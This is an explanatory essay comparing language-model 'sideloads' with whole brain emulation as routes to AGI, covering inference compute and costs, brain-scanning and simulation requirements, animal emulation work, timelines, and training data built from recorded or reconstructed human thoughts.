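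Prices have fallen accordingly. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash costs $0.60 per million output tokens off-peak and twice that at peak times (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). At the assumed human pace of five tokens a second, an hour of writing costs 1 or 2 cents. Rereading a day's thought from the cache costs less than a tenth of a cent off-peak. Artificial Analysis measured the October version at 230 tokens a second, 46 times the human pace. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token and costs $4 per million tokens, or about 7 cents an hour at the human pace.

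However, a model may get much less done in an hour of writing than a person does in an hour of work. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person about an hour, drawn from a study by the AI evaluation group METR. At five tokens a second, a person thinks through 18,000 tokens in an hour, so the model needs roughly 6 to 56 times as many. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, a 2026 forum post, gives somewhat higher numbers, from the low millions to the low tens of millions of tokens for a full human workday.

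Part of the difference may be that much human thinking never becomes words. An engineer can see what is wrong with a diagram by looking at it, but a language model has to work it out in writing. Models also write more when users set them to give better answers. V4.1-Flash has a reasoning effort setting that runs from 1 to 100. Raising it from 25 to 100 lifted the average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and used about two and a half times as many tokens.

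These extra tokens roughly cancel the savings on each one. At V4.1-Flash's cost per token, an hour-long task would take

32 billion × 100,000 to 1 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP

A model of GPT-3's size that thought at human pace for an hour would use

350 billion × 18,000 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP

So the work takes between half and five times the arithmetic that the commenter's estimate implies. This comparison combines GPT-5's token counts with the computing needed to run V4.1-Flash, which may well need more tokens than GPT-5 did. Artificial Analysis calls V4.1-Flash very verbose. It wrote 210 million tokens during the index's tests, while the median model wrote 140 million.

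For tasks that current models can finish, then, the commenter's estimate of the computing power needed was about right, though it involved no calculation. Memory needs haven't fallen the way arithmetic needs have. Kimi K2.6 uses few of its trillion parameters at a time, but storing them all takes 500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, compared with 350 gigabytes for GPT-3.

The evidence is weaker for sideloads. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash partly by rewarding it for success and partly by distilling more than 40 other models into it. Its results show that a model can perform this well while using little computing power, but not that imitating people would have been enough to make it this capable.

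### How many workers could the world's chips run?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s for running its models and that GPT-5 was producing about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a worker thinks through 240,000 tokens in eight hours, that output matches 80 million workers. If an hour's work takes as many tokens as GPT-5 used on the METR tasks, the output matches between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million. Dividing the hardware's computing power by a common guess at the brain's would have given only about 100,000. These counts apply only to tasks AI can already do.

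Epoch AI later estimated how fast all the Nvidia Blackwell chips in the world at the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6. These chips, the generation after the H100, made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Together they could generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request included 8,000 tokens of input. The rate fell to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input and to 500 million with 128,000, because longer texts need larger caches.

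At five tokens a second, even the lowest figure would support 100 million streams of thought. But to finish an hour-long task of 100,000 to a million tokens in an hour, a model needs to run at 28 to 280 tokens a second. At those rates, the chips could run roughly 20 to 200 million workers if each has 25,000 tokens to read, but only 2 to 18 million if each has 128,000. Long projects tend to need the longer texts, so the lower range is probably the better guide to research or engineering.

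Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, based their estimate on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips, because its supply limits how many chips the industry can make. They concluded that hardware produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives the range for the most capable models as 33 to 171 million at once. Earlier guesses were of the same order. The forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *Counting AGIs*, expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AGI arrived.

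In *Compute as People*, Milkweed estimates from prices and studies of AI agents that an hour of expert work takes about half an hour on an H100, again only for tasks that models can already do. That is 4 to 16 times as much chip time as the GPT-3 calculation gives for an hour of thought. At that rate, Nvidia's installed chips at the end of 2024 would have been equivalent to about 1 per cent of the world's knowledge workers. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. Two more years of such growth would raise Milkweed's figure to about 11 per cent, even if the models did not improve. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Li, found that arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same period, so the capacity to run agents may be growing faster than arithmetic capacity alone suggests.

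So the commenter was right that there would be enough hardware to run such models in large numbers, but most of it is already in use. Epoch AI put possible demand from software engineers alone at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. It found that overall use was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The first human-level sideloads would have to compete for chips with other uses of AI. They could probably afford to, because a software engineer's hour costs $50 to $100, and GPT-5 could do an hour-long task for $1 to $10.

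## What would it take to emulate a whole brain, and how near is it?

To emulate a whole brain, someone must first scan a brain finely enough to map its wiring, and work out the rules by which its cells signal and learn. These are bigger obstacles than computing power, though an emulation would need far more of it than a sideload. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

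### Scanning a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and roughly 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where signals pass between neurons. The synapse count could be far from correct, since estimates for the whole brain range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The most precise synapse estimate, 164 trillion, covers only the neocortex, the brain's outer layer.

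Tracing the thinnest nerve fibres requires a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At 10 nanometres, an image of a 1.2-litre brain would contain about 10<sup>21</sup> points. No known method can produce images that fine from deep inside a living brain, so technicians have to preserve a dead one with chemicals and cut it up.

Electron microscopes are the established tool. A machine cuts the tissue into layers tens of nanometres thick and scans each layer with beams of electrons. The fastest models use 91 beams and, allowing for stoppages, record 100 to 200 million points a second. Zanichelli and colleagues give the illustration of 20 such machines scanning a mouse brain at the top speed, which would take about four years, or 80 machine-years. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by the LessWrong user djbinder, scales this up to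 about 190,000 machine-years for a human brain, at a cost of roughly $100 billion, but it treats the hypothetical mouse scan as a real one. The largest piece of mouse brain Zanichelli and colleagues list as densely mapped is one cubic millimetre.

Expansion microscopy may be cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells in water and stretches the tissue to at least 16 times its original width, so an ordinary light microscope can show details that were too small to see before. One such method, LICONN, imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in six and a half hours. At that speed, scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 machine-years. A newer kind of light microscope records 56 times as fast, but not yet sharply enough to trace every neuron. If engineers could combine that speed with LICONN's sharpness, the scan would take 16,000 machine-years, and djbinder estimates it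 would cost around $4 billion.

Expansion microscopy can also show some of the brain's chemistry. An electron microscope shows the shape of a synapse but very little about the proteins in it, which affect how strongly it responds. Researchers can attach coloured labels to about 20 kinds of protein in expanded tissue over several rounds of staining and imaging. Each round adds time and cost, and nobody knows how many proteins an emulation would need to include.

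Software then traces each neuron through the images, and people correct its mistakes. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, reviewers spent more than three and a half hours on each neuron, and the first release included only 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that rate, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, made correction 84 times as fast on high-quality images, but a whole brain would still take 1.8 million people a year of full-time work.

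Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) that mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the first worm and about $100 in recent work on small animals. For a map of the human brain to cost about $1 billion, the cost per neuron would have to fall to one cent. Schons and djbinder both expect AI to take over nearly all the correcting of tracing errors. This is plausible, because each correction that people make also becomes training data for the next tracing program.

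The raw images of a human brain would fill one to three zettabytes, a sizeable share of the world's 16 zettabytes of digital storage in 2025. Compression could shrink them about a hundredfold. The finished map, at about 100 bits per synapse, would take up roughly 2 petabytes, or a few millionths of the raw data.

### Finding the rules

A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not what they do with the signals they receive. For events lasting from milliseconds to seconds, neuroscientists have had good equations for decades. The simplest useful one, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, treats a neuron as a leaky store of electric charge. Its voltage *V* changes according to

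τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>) + *RI*

where *I* is the incoming current, *R* is the cell's resistance and τ sets how fast the charge leaks away. When *V* crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a brief pulse, or spike, and *V* drops back. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which dates from 1952, adds the channels that let sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane. Modellers can also divide a neuron into several compartments, because a branch can respond to its inputs separately from the cell body. They disagree about how much of this detail matters.

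An emulation also needs numbers for every neuron and synapse, such as a neuron's threshold or a synapse's strength. Ideally, researchers would set these from recordings of the living brain, but the best recordings reach only about one million of a mouse's 70 million neurons, and only hundreds of neurons in people. For large brains, researchers will have to estimate most of the numbers from the scan. Some evidence suggests they can, since in one part of the mouse cortex a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength.

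The update rules, by which neurons and synapses change as the brain learns, are much less well understood. Synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones over days and weeks. In one common model of learning, a synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the sending neuron fires just after. Simple versions of this model fail when neurons fire in bursts or at different rates. Better versions fit particular laboratory experiments, but nobody knows whether they also hold for ordinary brain activity.

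The main obstacle to finding the rules by which synapses change is measurement. Researchers would need to watch the same synapses over hours or days in an intact brain, but the microscopes that are sharp enough work only on dead tissue, so they show each synapse at a single moment.

Most emulation models therefore leave out long-term learning, including both models for which Zanichelli and colleagues calculate hardware needs. The long-term strengths of the synapses stay fixed while the model runs. In djbinder's view, such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but not longer.

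An emulation that could not change its synapses would be more handicapped than a sideload with fixed parameters, which can still use whatever is in its context window. A brain stores the morning's events largely by changing its synapses, so the emulation would resemble a person with severe amnesia. It might keep notes, but it could not learn a new job.

The memo also argues that the update rules must be very accurate. Antidepressants, sedatives and even a small variation in one gene can change how people feel, remember and think, while patients who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still speak and reason. So an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person on a long course of drugs. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because sedatives such as benzodiazepines strengthen fast inhibitory signals, and their effects are therefore evidence that fast signalling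 must be accurate too. An employer could also accept some change of personality if the emulation still did good work.

Researchers could find the rules by growing human neurons in dishes, stimulating them, preserving them at a chosen moment and measuring what had changed. The memo estimates that each measurement would cost $30 to $100. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. Nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron, so the number of measurements needed is a guess. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and more money would not speed this up. But most differences between people probably lie in their wiring, so much of this work might need doing only once.

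### How much detail, and how much computing power?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap sets out several levels of detail for modelling a brain. A model that treats neurons in groups would need about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, a network of simple spiking neurons about 10<sup>18</sup>, a model with detailed electrical activity in each cell about 10<sup>22</sup>, and one that follows the spread of protein complexes inside cells about 10<sup>30</sup>. Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the requirements as radically uncertain, because only experiments can show which level is right.

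In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith asked instead how much computing would be enough to perform the brain's tasks by any method. One of his approaches was to count the spikes that reach synapses, which he put at between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>15</sup> per second. If each needs between 1 and 100 FLOP, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough, given the right software.

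That number, about the peak speed of one H100, became a common yardstick in forecasts of AGI, but it now looks high for some kinds of work. A computer running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for an hour performs 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. The earlier estimate for a current language model doing an hour-long software task was 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, between a hundredth and a thousandth as many. But a brain also sees, moves and learns during that hour, and Carlsmith's estimate covers all of it.

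An emulation needs more than either figure because it has to reproduce the brain's parts. The memo starts from the more detailed of the two models in the 2025 report. Each neuron has five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley channels, and each synapse keeps track of how recent use has weakened or boosted it. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second:

neurons: 86 billion × 3.45 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s

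synapses: 170 trillion × 80,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98 per cent of it. Anthropic's Claude helped write the memo and produced most of the appendices containing the detailed calculations, so those calculations are worth checking.

This total agrees well with the web summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), which estimates that a human-scale model would need about 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The agreement does not independently confirm the total, because djbinder took the computing requirements of each neuron and synapse from that project's data.

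The two sources differ more over hardware. An H100 reaches 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s only when multiplying regular grids of numbers, as language models do. Brain connections are scattered, so an emulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which djbinder rates at 6.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s. At that speed, the arithmetic alone would need about 200,000 H100s. Zanichelli and colleagues used the higher speed when they judged that a cluster of 100,000 could run the emulation.

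Moving data further increases the number of chips needed. If the chips had to read every synapse 10,000 times a second, a simple calculation gives nine million H100s. The memo's estimate of 400,000 to a million assumes that chips can reuse most of the data already fetched.

### Waiting for spikes

Nearly all of that work is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires between one and five times a second, so in more than 99.9 per cent of the updates nothing has reached the synapse. Between spikes, the synapse's state fades along a known curve. A program can leave it alone and calculate the current value when the next spike arrives, which takes about 100 FLOP. At one spike a second, the synapses then need only

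170 trillion × 100 = 1.7 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s

The neurons still need constant updates, so the total falls to about 3.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, a 44-fold reduction. Adding long-term learning and allowing for slow communication between chips raises the requirement, while lower-precision arithmetic reduces it. The memo's final effective range is 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s.

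The same method can cut the work in Zanichelli and colleagues' detailed model by at most about 50 times, because it doesn't reduce the neurons' share, which is about a fiftieth of the total. Their claim of a reduction of several orders of magnitude therefore can't be right for that model. The memo's estimate of 10 to 50 times is easier to defend.

Memory then becomes the main constraint, since a synapse takes up space even when the program leaves it alone. At 16 bytes each, 170 trillion synapses need 2.7 petabytes. Storing what they need for learning doubles that to about 5, and lower precision brings it back down to about 3.5. At 80 gigabytes per chip:

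3.5 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes ≈ 44,000 H100s

The memo estimates that 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents are needed, with a central estimate of 20,000. Both lower figures assume that developers can delete many of the weakest synapses without spoiling the emulation, which nobody has tested in a model like this. The safer estimate is therefore 40,000, though even that would be about six times too low if a brain has 1,000 trillion synapses. Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips would help because each holds 288 gigabytes, but they cost more. The memo also counts the saving from lower precision twice when it calculates how many chips the arithmetic requires, but after correcting this, memory still determines the number of chips needed.

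At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation running at human speed would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and it could not run much faster. With 20,000 chips, each holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. Each update covers a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, so at five times human speed it must finish within 20 microseconds, including all messages between chips. At ten times human speed the limit would be 10 microseconds, which is too short even for updating the neurons.

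Five times human speed is a theoretical limit, and real simulations have been far slower. In a 2024 study, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, and the model ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time. It had fewer than 50 trillion synapses, and its wiring was extrapolated from brain scans far too coarse to show individual cells.

### Compared with a stream of thought

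The table compares these figures with the earlier estimate for a language model of GPT-3's size generating five tokens a second. The costs are based on a price of $2.74 an hour for every chip and on emulations that run at human speed.

| | FLOP/s | H100s | Cost per hour of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3-scale stream | 1.75 × 10<sup>12</sup> | about one ninth | 31 cents |
| Emulation that updates synapses when spikes arrive | 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> | 10,000 to 40,000 | $27,000 to $110,000 |
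| Emulation that updates everything at every step | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 400,000 to 1 million | $1.1 million to $2.7 million |

Even the efficient emulation needs 170,000 to 570,000 times as much arithmetic as the stream and costs roughly 90,000 to 350,000 times as much. If it ran at five times human speed, an hour of its thought would cost a fifth of the amount shown. The gap also narrows if the comparison is per hour of work, because language models use many more tokens than people do, but it would still be a factor of thousands.

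Emulation takes so much computing power because it copies the mechanism of thought, not just the output. Before an emulated person can think of the next word, the computer has to simulate all the brain's activity, including the activity that controls balance and eye movement.

Copying the brain's mechanism has an advantage over imitating behaviour when the record of behaviour is incomplete. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that learns from someone's diary. If a visitor asks about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, the model will probably invent an answer. An accurate emulation would contain the memory or could report that there was none. The same advantage could matter at work, when a problem resembles nothing in the training data. But current language models already handle many unfamiliar problems, so an employer would pay extra for an emulation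 only to do work that a model could not learn by imitation.

Distilling the emulation into a smaller network might lower the computing power it needs. Carlsmith's estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is 300 to 1,000 times less than the efficient emulation needs, so a large reduction may be possible. At that rate, the distilled copy would still need 570 times as much arithmetic as the GPT-3-scale stream.

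How well this works depends on what the smaller network learns from, and words alone provide very little data. An emulated person thinking at five tokens a second for 16 hours a day would produce about 105 million tokens a year. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take one emulation nearly 2,900 years to produce. Running the emulation for a year at human speed on 20,000 chips would cost about $480 million. The developer could instead fine-tune an existing language model on the emulation's words, but most of the ability would then come from the language model, as with today's sideloads.

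The activity inside the emulation is a much richer source. If the brain divides cleanly into regions, a developer could train a small network for each region to reproduce the signals entering and leaving it, then join the networks. djbinder thinks that a few seconds of behaviour could probably be distilled with reasonable resources, but is much less confident about distilling how a person's beliefs and memories develop over months, which might require running the emulation for months or years of simulated time. These slower changes matter a good deal for a worker who has to see a long project through.

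### Worms, flies and mice

Researchers have come closest to an emulation in animals with very small brains. In 1986 they published the first complete wiring map, of a worm with about 300 neurons. The most advanced worm model in the memo, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic crawling, but its synapses are fixed and it can't learn. Modellers lack the data to set their models' parameters, because the best recordings of activity cover only about half of the worm's neurons, for only a few minutes at a time. A crawling worm also twists too quickly for current software to follow each cell. Computing power is not the obstacle, since chips from the 1980s could already run 300 simple neurons.

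Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the wiring of a female fly's brain to predict which neurons respond when the animal tastes sugar, and the predictions matched recordings reasonably well. But Schons points out that the model covered only a little feeding and grooming behavior, and that most of the virtual brain stayed silent so it wouldn't interfere.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, connected that model to a simulated body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes the result. Signals from the simulated senses pass through 139,255 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and about 50 million synapses, then drive the body. The simulated fly walked, groomed itself and searched for food, and Eon reported 91 per cent behavioural accuracy.

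The accuracy figure covers only a handful of behaviours. The fly has no update rules, so it can't form a memory or learn to avoid danger. Nobody scanned its body, and the team could not trace the motor neurons, so they guessed which brain activity signalled an intention to move and chose how to link it to the body's movements. Nexithon Technologies concludes that behaviour depends mostly on wiring and that a model of each neuron that needs little computing power may be enough. The demonstration partly supports that view, but some of the fly's skill may come from the links and the simulated body. It provides little evidence about the flexible thinking that AGI would need.

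A better map appeared in September 2026, when Google Research, the Janelia research campus and colleagues in Cambridge published one of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord as well as the brain. It contains 166,700 neurons and 124.2 million connections. The cord carries commands to the legs and wings, so the map fills in part of what Eon had to guess. Correcting the map took an estimated 44 person-years, yet only 40.1 per cent of the connections have a corrected neuron at both ends. Hobbyists soon used a simulation of the nervous system to control characters in Minecraft and Doom.

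The next big step is the mouse, which has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that a full map of a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with human correction adding $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks that better tracing and expansion microscopy could bring this down to about five years and $100 million, though later in the essay he puts the cost of a first map in the low hundreds of millions. The US National Institutes of Health is paying for a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

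Some researchers are building "digital twins" of parts of the mouse brain without waiting for a map of the wiring. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one built in 2025 by a team that included researchers at Stanford. The team trained a neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network could then predict how the neurons would respond to new images. The method resembles sideloading because the network learns from recorded activity instead of copying the wiring. Such a twin could help researchers set the parameters of an emulation, but it only models how a mouse sees, which is still far from modelling how it learns or decides.

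### How long it might take

Schons expects an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young zebrafish, within three to eight years, given about $100 million in funding. If that succeeds, he optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows that costs could be ten times as high, and that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer.

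He also estimates that a first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at today's prices for microscopes and storage. That is more than his figure for the whole emulation, so the two estimates are consistent only if those prices fall a great deal first.

These first emulations would probably combine data from many people rather than copy any one person, which matters little for AGI. Schons lists changes in wiring among the parts that any viable emulation must have, so the estimated dates seem to refer to something more useful than a brain that cannot learn. In the memo, djbinder reads the estimate as covering only such a brain.

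Could AI speed all this up? Schons expects it to help enormously with some steps, but doubts that the gains will multiply through a long series of laboratory procedures that take the time they take. The memo goes further and supposes that AGI arrives first and does all the thinking. Three jobs would remain, mostly in sequence:

1. Find the update rules, with at least one batch of living neurons to test them, in 3 to 12 months.
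2. Scan a mouse, run the emulation and compare it with real mice, in 2 to 4 months.
3. Prepare, scan and reconstruct a human brain, in 2 to 4 months.

These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo gives about six months as the very optimistic case, slightly less than its own steps allow, and describes more than a year as more realistic. The fast version would need about $10 billion of equipment. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 microscopes of a kind that doesn't yet exist, and scanning it in three months would take about four times as many. If the mouse emulation failed because the scan had missed an important protein, the team would have to start again with another mouse.

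The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that a much more intelligent AI would still have to slice and photograph brains. In the memo, djbinder doubts that there is a fundamentally faster way, because the details are so small and lie throughout the tissue, but admits not having looked very hard for one. The delay also depends on how much testing people insist on, since a cautious team might want to emulate a monkey first.

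Even after the first successful emulation, hardware would limit how many could run. The memo assumes that the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 are equivalent to 40 million H100s. At 20,000 H100s per emulation, all of those chips together could run 2,000 emulations, or tens of millions of language-model agents instead. So there would be almost no compute overhang when the first emulation appeared, unless distillation worked very well.

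Emulation is therefore unlikely to produce the first AGI. Spending on the scale of the AI industry's could bring Schons's dates forward, but current funding is far lower. An emulation would probably come first only if work on other kinds of AI stopped for decades while brain research continued.

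## What would a thinking sideload be trained on?

A sideload that thinks needs examples of thinking, which published text mostly leaves out, as the commenter who made the GPT-3 estimate noted. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) describes web text as the compressed outcome of a much longer thought process, and suggests that this may be why language models need so much of it. The commenter expected language models to write the missing text. Kosoy replied that a shortage of data might hold sideloads back even with plenty of computing power.

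### Why longer thoughts need more data

Kosoy objects that simulating a competent AI researcher would take a more specialised dataset than simulating an average person, and far fewer people could contribute to it. A dataset might still be good enough to simulate an average person, which would be enough to automate many jobs.

The amount of data may also have to grow with coherence time, which is how long a model can sustain a line of thought before it drifts or fails. A record of someone's work includes many effects whose causes were not recorded. For example, an engineer might drop a design because of a phone call, or change her plan because a supplier went bankrupt. The learner can't model the world that produced these events, so it needs enough examples for them to average out.

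Suppose outside influences shift what the engineer does in each episode by a random amount of typical size σ. After averaging *n* separate episodes, the learner is left with an error of about

σ / √*n*

With 1,000 episodes, the error falls to about 3 per cent of σ. Recording that many ten-minute episodes would take 167 hours, or about a month of working time, while recording that many month-long episodes would take 83 years.

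Kosoy's theoretical reason is that a learner whose hypotheses don't include the true process has to rely on averages. Averages settle only if the process keeps returning to its typical states, a property called ergodicity. All the results Kosoy knew of for Bayesian learners of this kind require ergodicity, and the amount of data the learners need grows with the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes for the starting state to stop affecting the process. Here the mixing time depends on the length of an episode. The coin whose runs of heads and tails keep doubling in length is the extreme case, because its averages never settle.

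The objection is strongest for skills that show only over the whole month, such as noticing in the third week that an approach has failed. But a working month contains 960 ten-minute stretches, and a learner can pick up much of an engineer's skill from them. A developer could also record 1,000 engineers for a month instead of one engineer for 83 years. Recording that many AI researchers would be harder because there are fewer of them. Kosoy also pointed out that a sideload that simulates progress goes beyond anything in its training data.

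Outside influences do less harm if the record includes them. The phone call is noise in a transcript of the engineer's thoughts, but a recording of everything she hears would include it as an input that explains what she did next. Kosoy therefore made an exception for training directly on a brain's inputs and outputs.

### Recording people as they think

The simplest way to collect thoughts is to ask people to say them aloud. Psychologists have done this for decades, but usually with only a handful of people because transcribing and coding the recordings took so long. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, automated that work and ran what they believe is the largest such experiment. They had 640 people talk while playing the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After they discarded silent or irrelevant recordings, 4,947 of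 the 6,400 trials were usable. Talking slowed people from 118 to 125 seconds per problem but didn't change which problems they found hard.

The usable recordings come to about 170 hours, or at most two million tokens at ordinary speaking speed. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 150,000 times as many. Matching that would take 25 million hours of speech, or 12,500 experts recording full-time for a year. At the participants' pay of about $25 per usable hour, this would cost around $600 million, which a large AI company could afford. At the $50 to $100 an hour that a software engineer costs, it would cost $1.3 billion to $2.5 billion. A developer who started from an existing language model would need much less speech, but nobody knows how much less.

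The quality of the data is a problem as well as its volume. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes 1,346 think-aloud transcripts from 236 people working on 30 problems that needed no special knowledge. Half the transcripts were 326 words or shorter. Only 38 per cent reached a correct answer, so a model that imitated them faithfully would usually be wrong.

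Records of people thinking aloud contain information that behaviour alone leaves out. In *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model look for mathematical models of how individual people choose between risky options. The models it found predicted new choices better when it could also use what people said while choosing. For 69.4 per cent of participants, these models also belonged to a different structural class from those it found using choices alone. This supports the worry that two different mechanisms can fit the same record of behaviour.

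For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 1,058 chatbot users to note privately why they sent each message and how they reacted to each reply, which produced 10,174 thoughts across 2,155 conversations. Access to these notes improved predictions of what users did next by 41.7 per cent in relative terms. Participants each worked on two tasks, for up to ten minutes per task, so the dataset does not show how someone thinks through a month-long project.

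The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, tried to buy longer records. MIRI (2021) announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which would pay writers to run text adventure games and write down what they were thinking as they invented each turn. MIRI wanted about 100 games of 1,000 turns, with some 250 words of thought per turn. It estimated that these would total 30 million words and take 20 author-years, and it set aside $1.2 million. It planned to retrain a model such as GPT-3 on the result. MIRI mainly wanted to make models easier to understand by having them write out thoughts that people could read and change, but it thought the stories might also become more coherent.

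MIRI stopped recruiting writers in October 2023 and closed the project in May 2024. MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the project neither produced the new kind of dataset MIRI had hoped for nor attracted someone who could run an organisation to produce it, and that the field had moved on. The failure shows how hard such work is to manage, but it is weak evidence about whether the data would have helped, because the planned training experiment depended on the missing dataset.

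Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, did run a training experiment, with artificial thoughts. Their agent moves through a grid of rooms, carrying out instructions such as fetching a key or putting a ball next to a box. A hand-written program can already solve these tasks, so Hu and Clune translated its internal plans into short sentences such as "open red door to explore" and recorded a million solutions with the plans attached. The agent learned to produce a thought at each step and then choose an action in the light of it. Training reduced the sum over all steps of

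−2 log *p*(recorded thought) − log *p*(recorded action)

so the agent lost points whenever it gave a low probability to what the program had thought or done.

This agent learned faster than one that imitated only the actions, and its lead grew as the tasks became less like those in training. When Hu and Clune gave it the program's thoughts during the test, it succeeded almost every time, even on the hardest tasks, so its failures came mainly from poor thinking. An early version kept switching between the same wrong plans because it had trained only on perfect thoughts and had never practised recovering from a bad one. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the program's thoughts with the agent's own during training. Like the perfect thoughts, published proofs and finished code seldom show anyone recovering from a mistake.

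The program's sentences described the plan that caused each action. People describe their own thinking less reliably, and Hu and Clune's proposed next source, YouTube videos in which people talk while they play or work, has the further problem that the speakers are addressing an audience. Hu and Clune expected filtering to remove remarks such as "please subscribe to my channel", but it wouldn't restore thoughts the speakers kept to themselves.

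### Guessing the thoughts behind finished text

If recording thoughts is too slow, a language model can try to reconstruct them from existing text. Ruan and colleagues split 480 million tokens of web pages about mathematics into short passages. For each passage, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. They then trained a small model, with 1.1 billion parameters, on both the passages and the invented thoughts.

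On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model scored 25.4 per cent. A copy given the same amount of training on repeats of the original pages scored 5.7 per cent, and one trained on 8 billion tokens of fresh pages scored 11.2 per cent. Training on paraphrases of the pages with added reasoning brought the score to 19.4 per cent, so the benefit of the thoughts came from more than the extra text.

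Ruan and colleagues also had a small model improve its own guesses, after some initial training on thoughts from GPT-4o-mini. For each passage *X*, the model proposed four possible thoughts, and the program gave each thought *Z* the weight

*w* = *p*(*Z*, *X*) / *q*(*Z* | *X*)

The numerator is the probability the model gives to the thought followed by the passage. It is high when the thought is simple and makes the passage easy to predict. The denominator is the probability that the model would propose that thought after seeing the passage, so dividing by it corrects for thoughts the model proposes too often. The program picked one of the four thoughts at random, in proportion to their weights, and the next model trained on the thoughts picked. Scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds. The method needed no answer key because it checked the thoughts against the passage.

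The benefit can also carry over to other subjects. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which training a 9-billion-parameter model on reconstructed thoughts behind legal texts raised its score on science and mathematics questions by 4.3 points. General habits such as recalling relevant facts and checking a step would explain this.

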